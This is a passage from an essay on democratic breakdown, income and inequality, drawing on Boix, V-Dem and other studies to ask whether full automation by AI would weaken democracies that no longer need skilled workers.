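The pattern is similar over a longer period. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half took place in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, in 1996 dollars, and none in a country above $10,000. Hungary may be the first exception. V-Dem, a research project that relies largely on experts' ratings, classifies it as an autocracy from 2018, when its income was well above $10,000. But the opposition won the mayor's office in Budapest in 2019, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether free elections had ended.

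Economic crises are also more dangerous to poorer democracies. Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Unemployment in the United States reached about 25 percent that year, and American democracy survived. The United States was richer and its democracy much older, but comparing two countries can't show which difference mattered.

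The evidence is less settled on whether inequality threatens wealthy democracies. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), found that inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where elected leaders weaken democracy. Even old, wealthy democracies were at greater risk if they were very unequal. Boix, however, cites a study of all independent countries since 1900 in which high development canceled the harm inequality did to democratic stability. He suggests that people who are already very rich lose little happiness by paying higher taxes.

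The two findings could both be right. Rau and Stokes studied erosion, which includes attacks on courts and the press that stop short of ending elections, in recent decades when elected leaders did most of the damage. Wealth might prevent a coup without preventing this slower decline. Inequality could also make erosion more likely by making voters angry enough to support a leader who attacks institutions, whereas the standard model describes a coup by frightened elites. AI would probably raise both average income and inequality, so one finding suggests it would make democracy more secure and the other suggests it would make democracy less secure.

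V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It found 45 countries becoming more autocratic, compared with the 42 that Von Knebel reports for 2023. Of those 45, 27 were democracies when their decline began, and only nine still were at the end of 2024. These numbers overstate how often decline ends a democracy, because countries that have already recovered are no longer on the list.

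Some researchers doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked at facts that depend less on experts' judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the preceding decade. More pessimistic news coverage may have made experts more pessimistic too. But leaders can weaken courts or frighten journalists in ways these measures don't capture.

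All of this evidence comes from countries that needed their people. High income might protect democracy because comfortable people have less to fight over, or because a rich economy has depended on millions of skilled workers whom a dictator can't easily force to do good work. The two explanations fit past cases equally well but make different predictions about full automation.

| | Poor country | Rich country that needs its people | Rich country that does not |
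| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of breakdown if wealth itself protects democracy | High | Low | Low |
| Risk if dependence on skilled workers protects it | High | Low | High |
| What researchers have observed | Many breakdowns | Very few breakdowns | No democracies to observe |

To learn whether voters can keep power without economic or military weight, researchers would have to find a rich democracy with little need for skilled workers. Another 50 years of French and Japanese elections would not help, because income would still rise and fall with the need for those workers. Norway and the countries that ended conscription do not fit either, since they still need their people's work and taxes. The small Gulf monarchies were never full democracies, and Przeworski and Limongi left them out of their statistics because oil provided so much of their income.

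Smaller changes could provide some evidence sooner. If automation spread at different speeds in otherwise similar democracies, researchers could check whether governments became less responsive where workers lost more bargaining power. They could also study towns where an automated plant had replaced most local jobs. But residents would still vote in a country that needed other workers, and its national government would still protect their rights.
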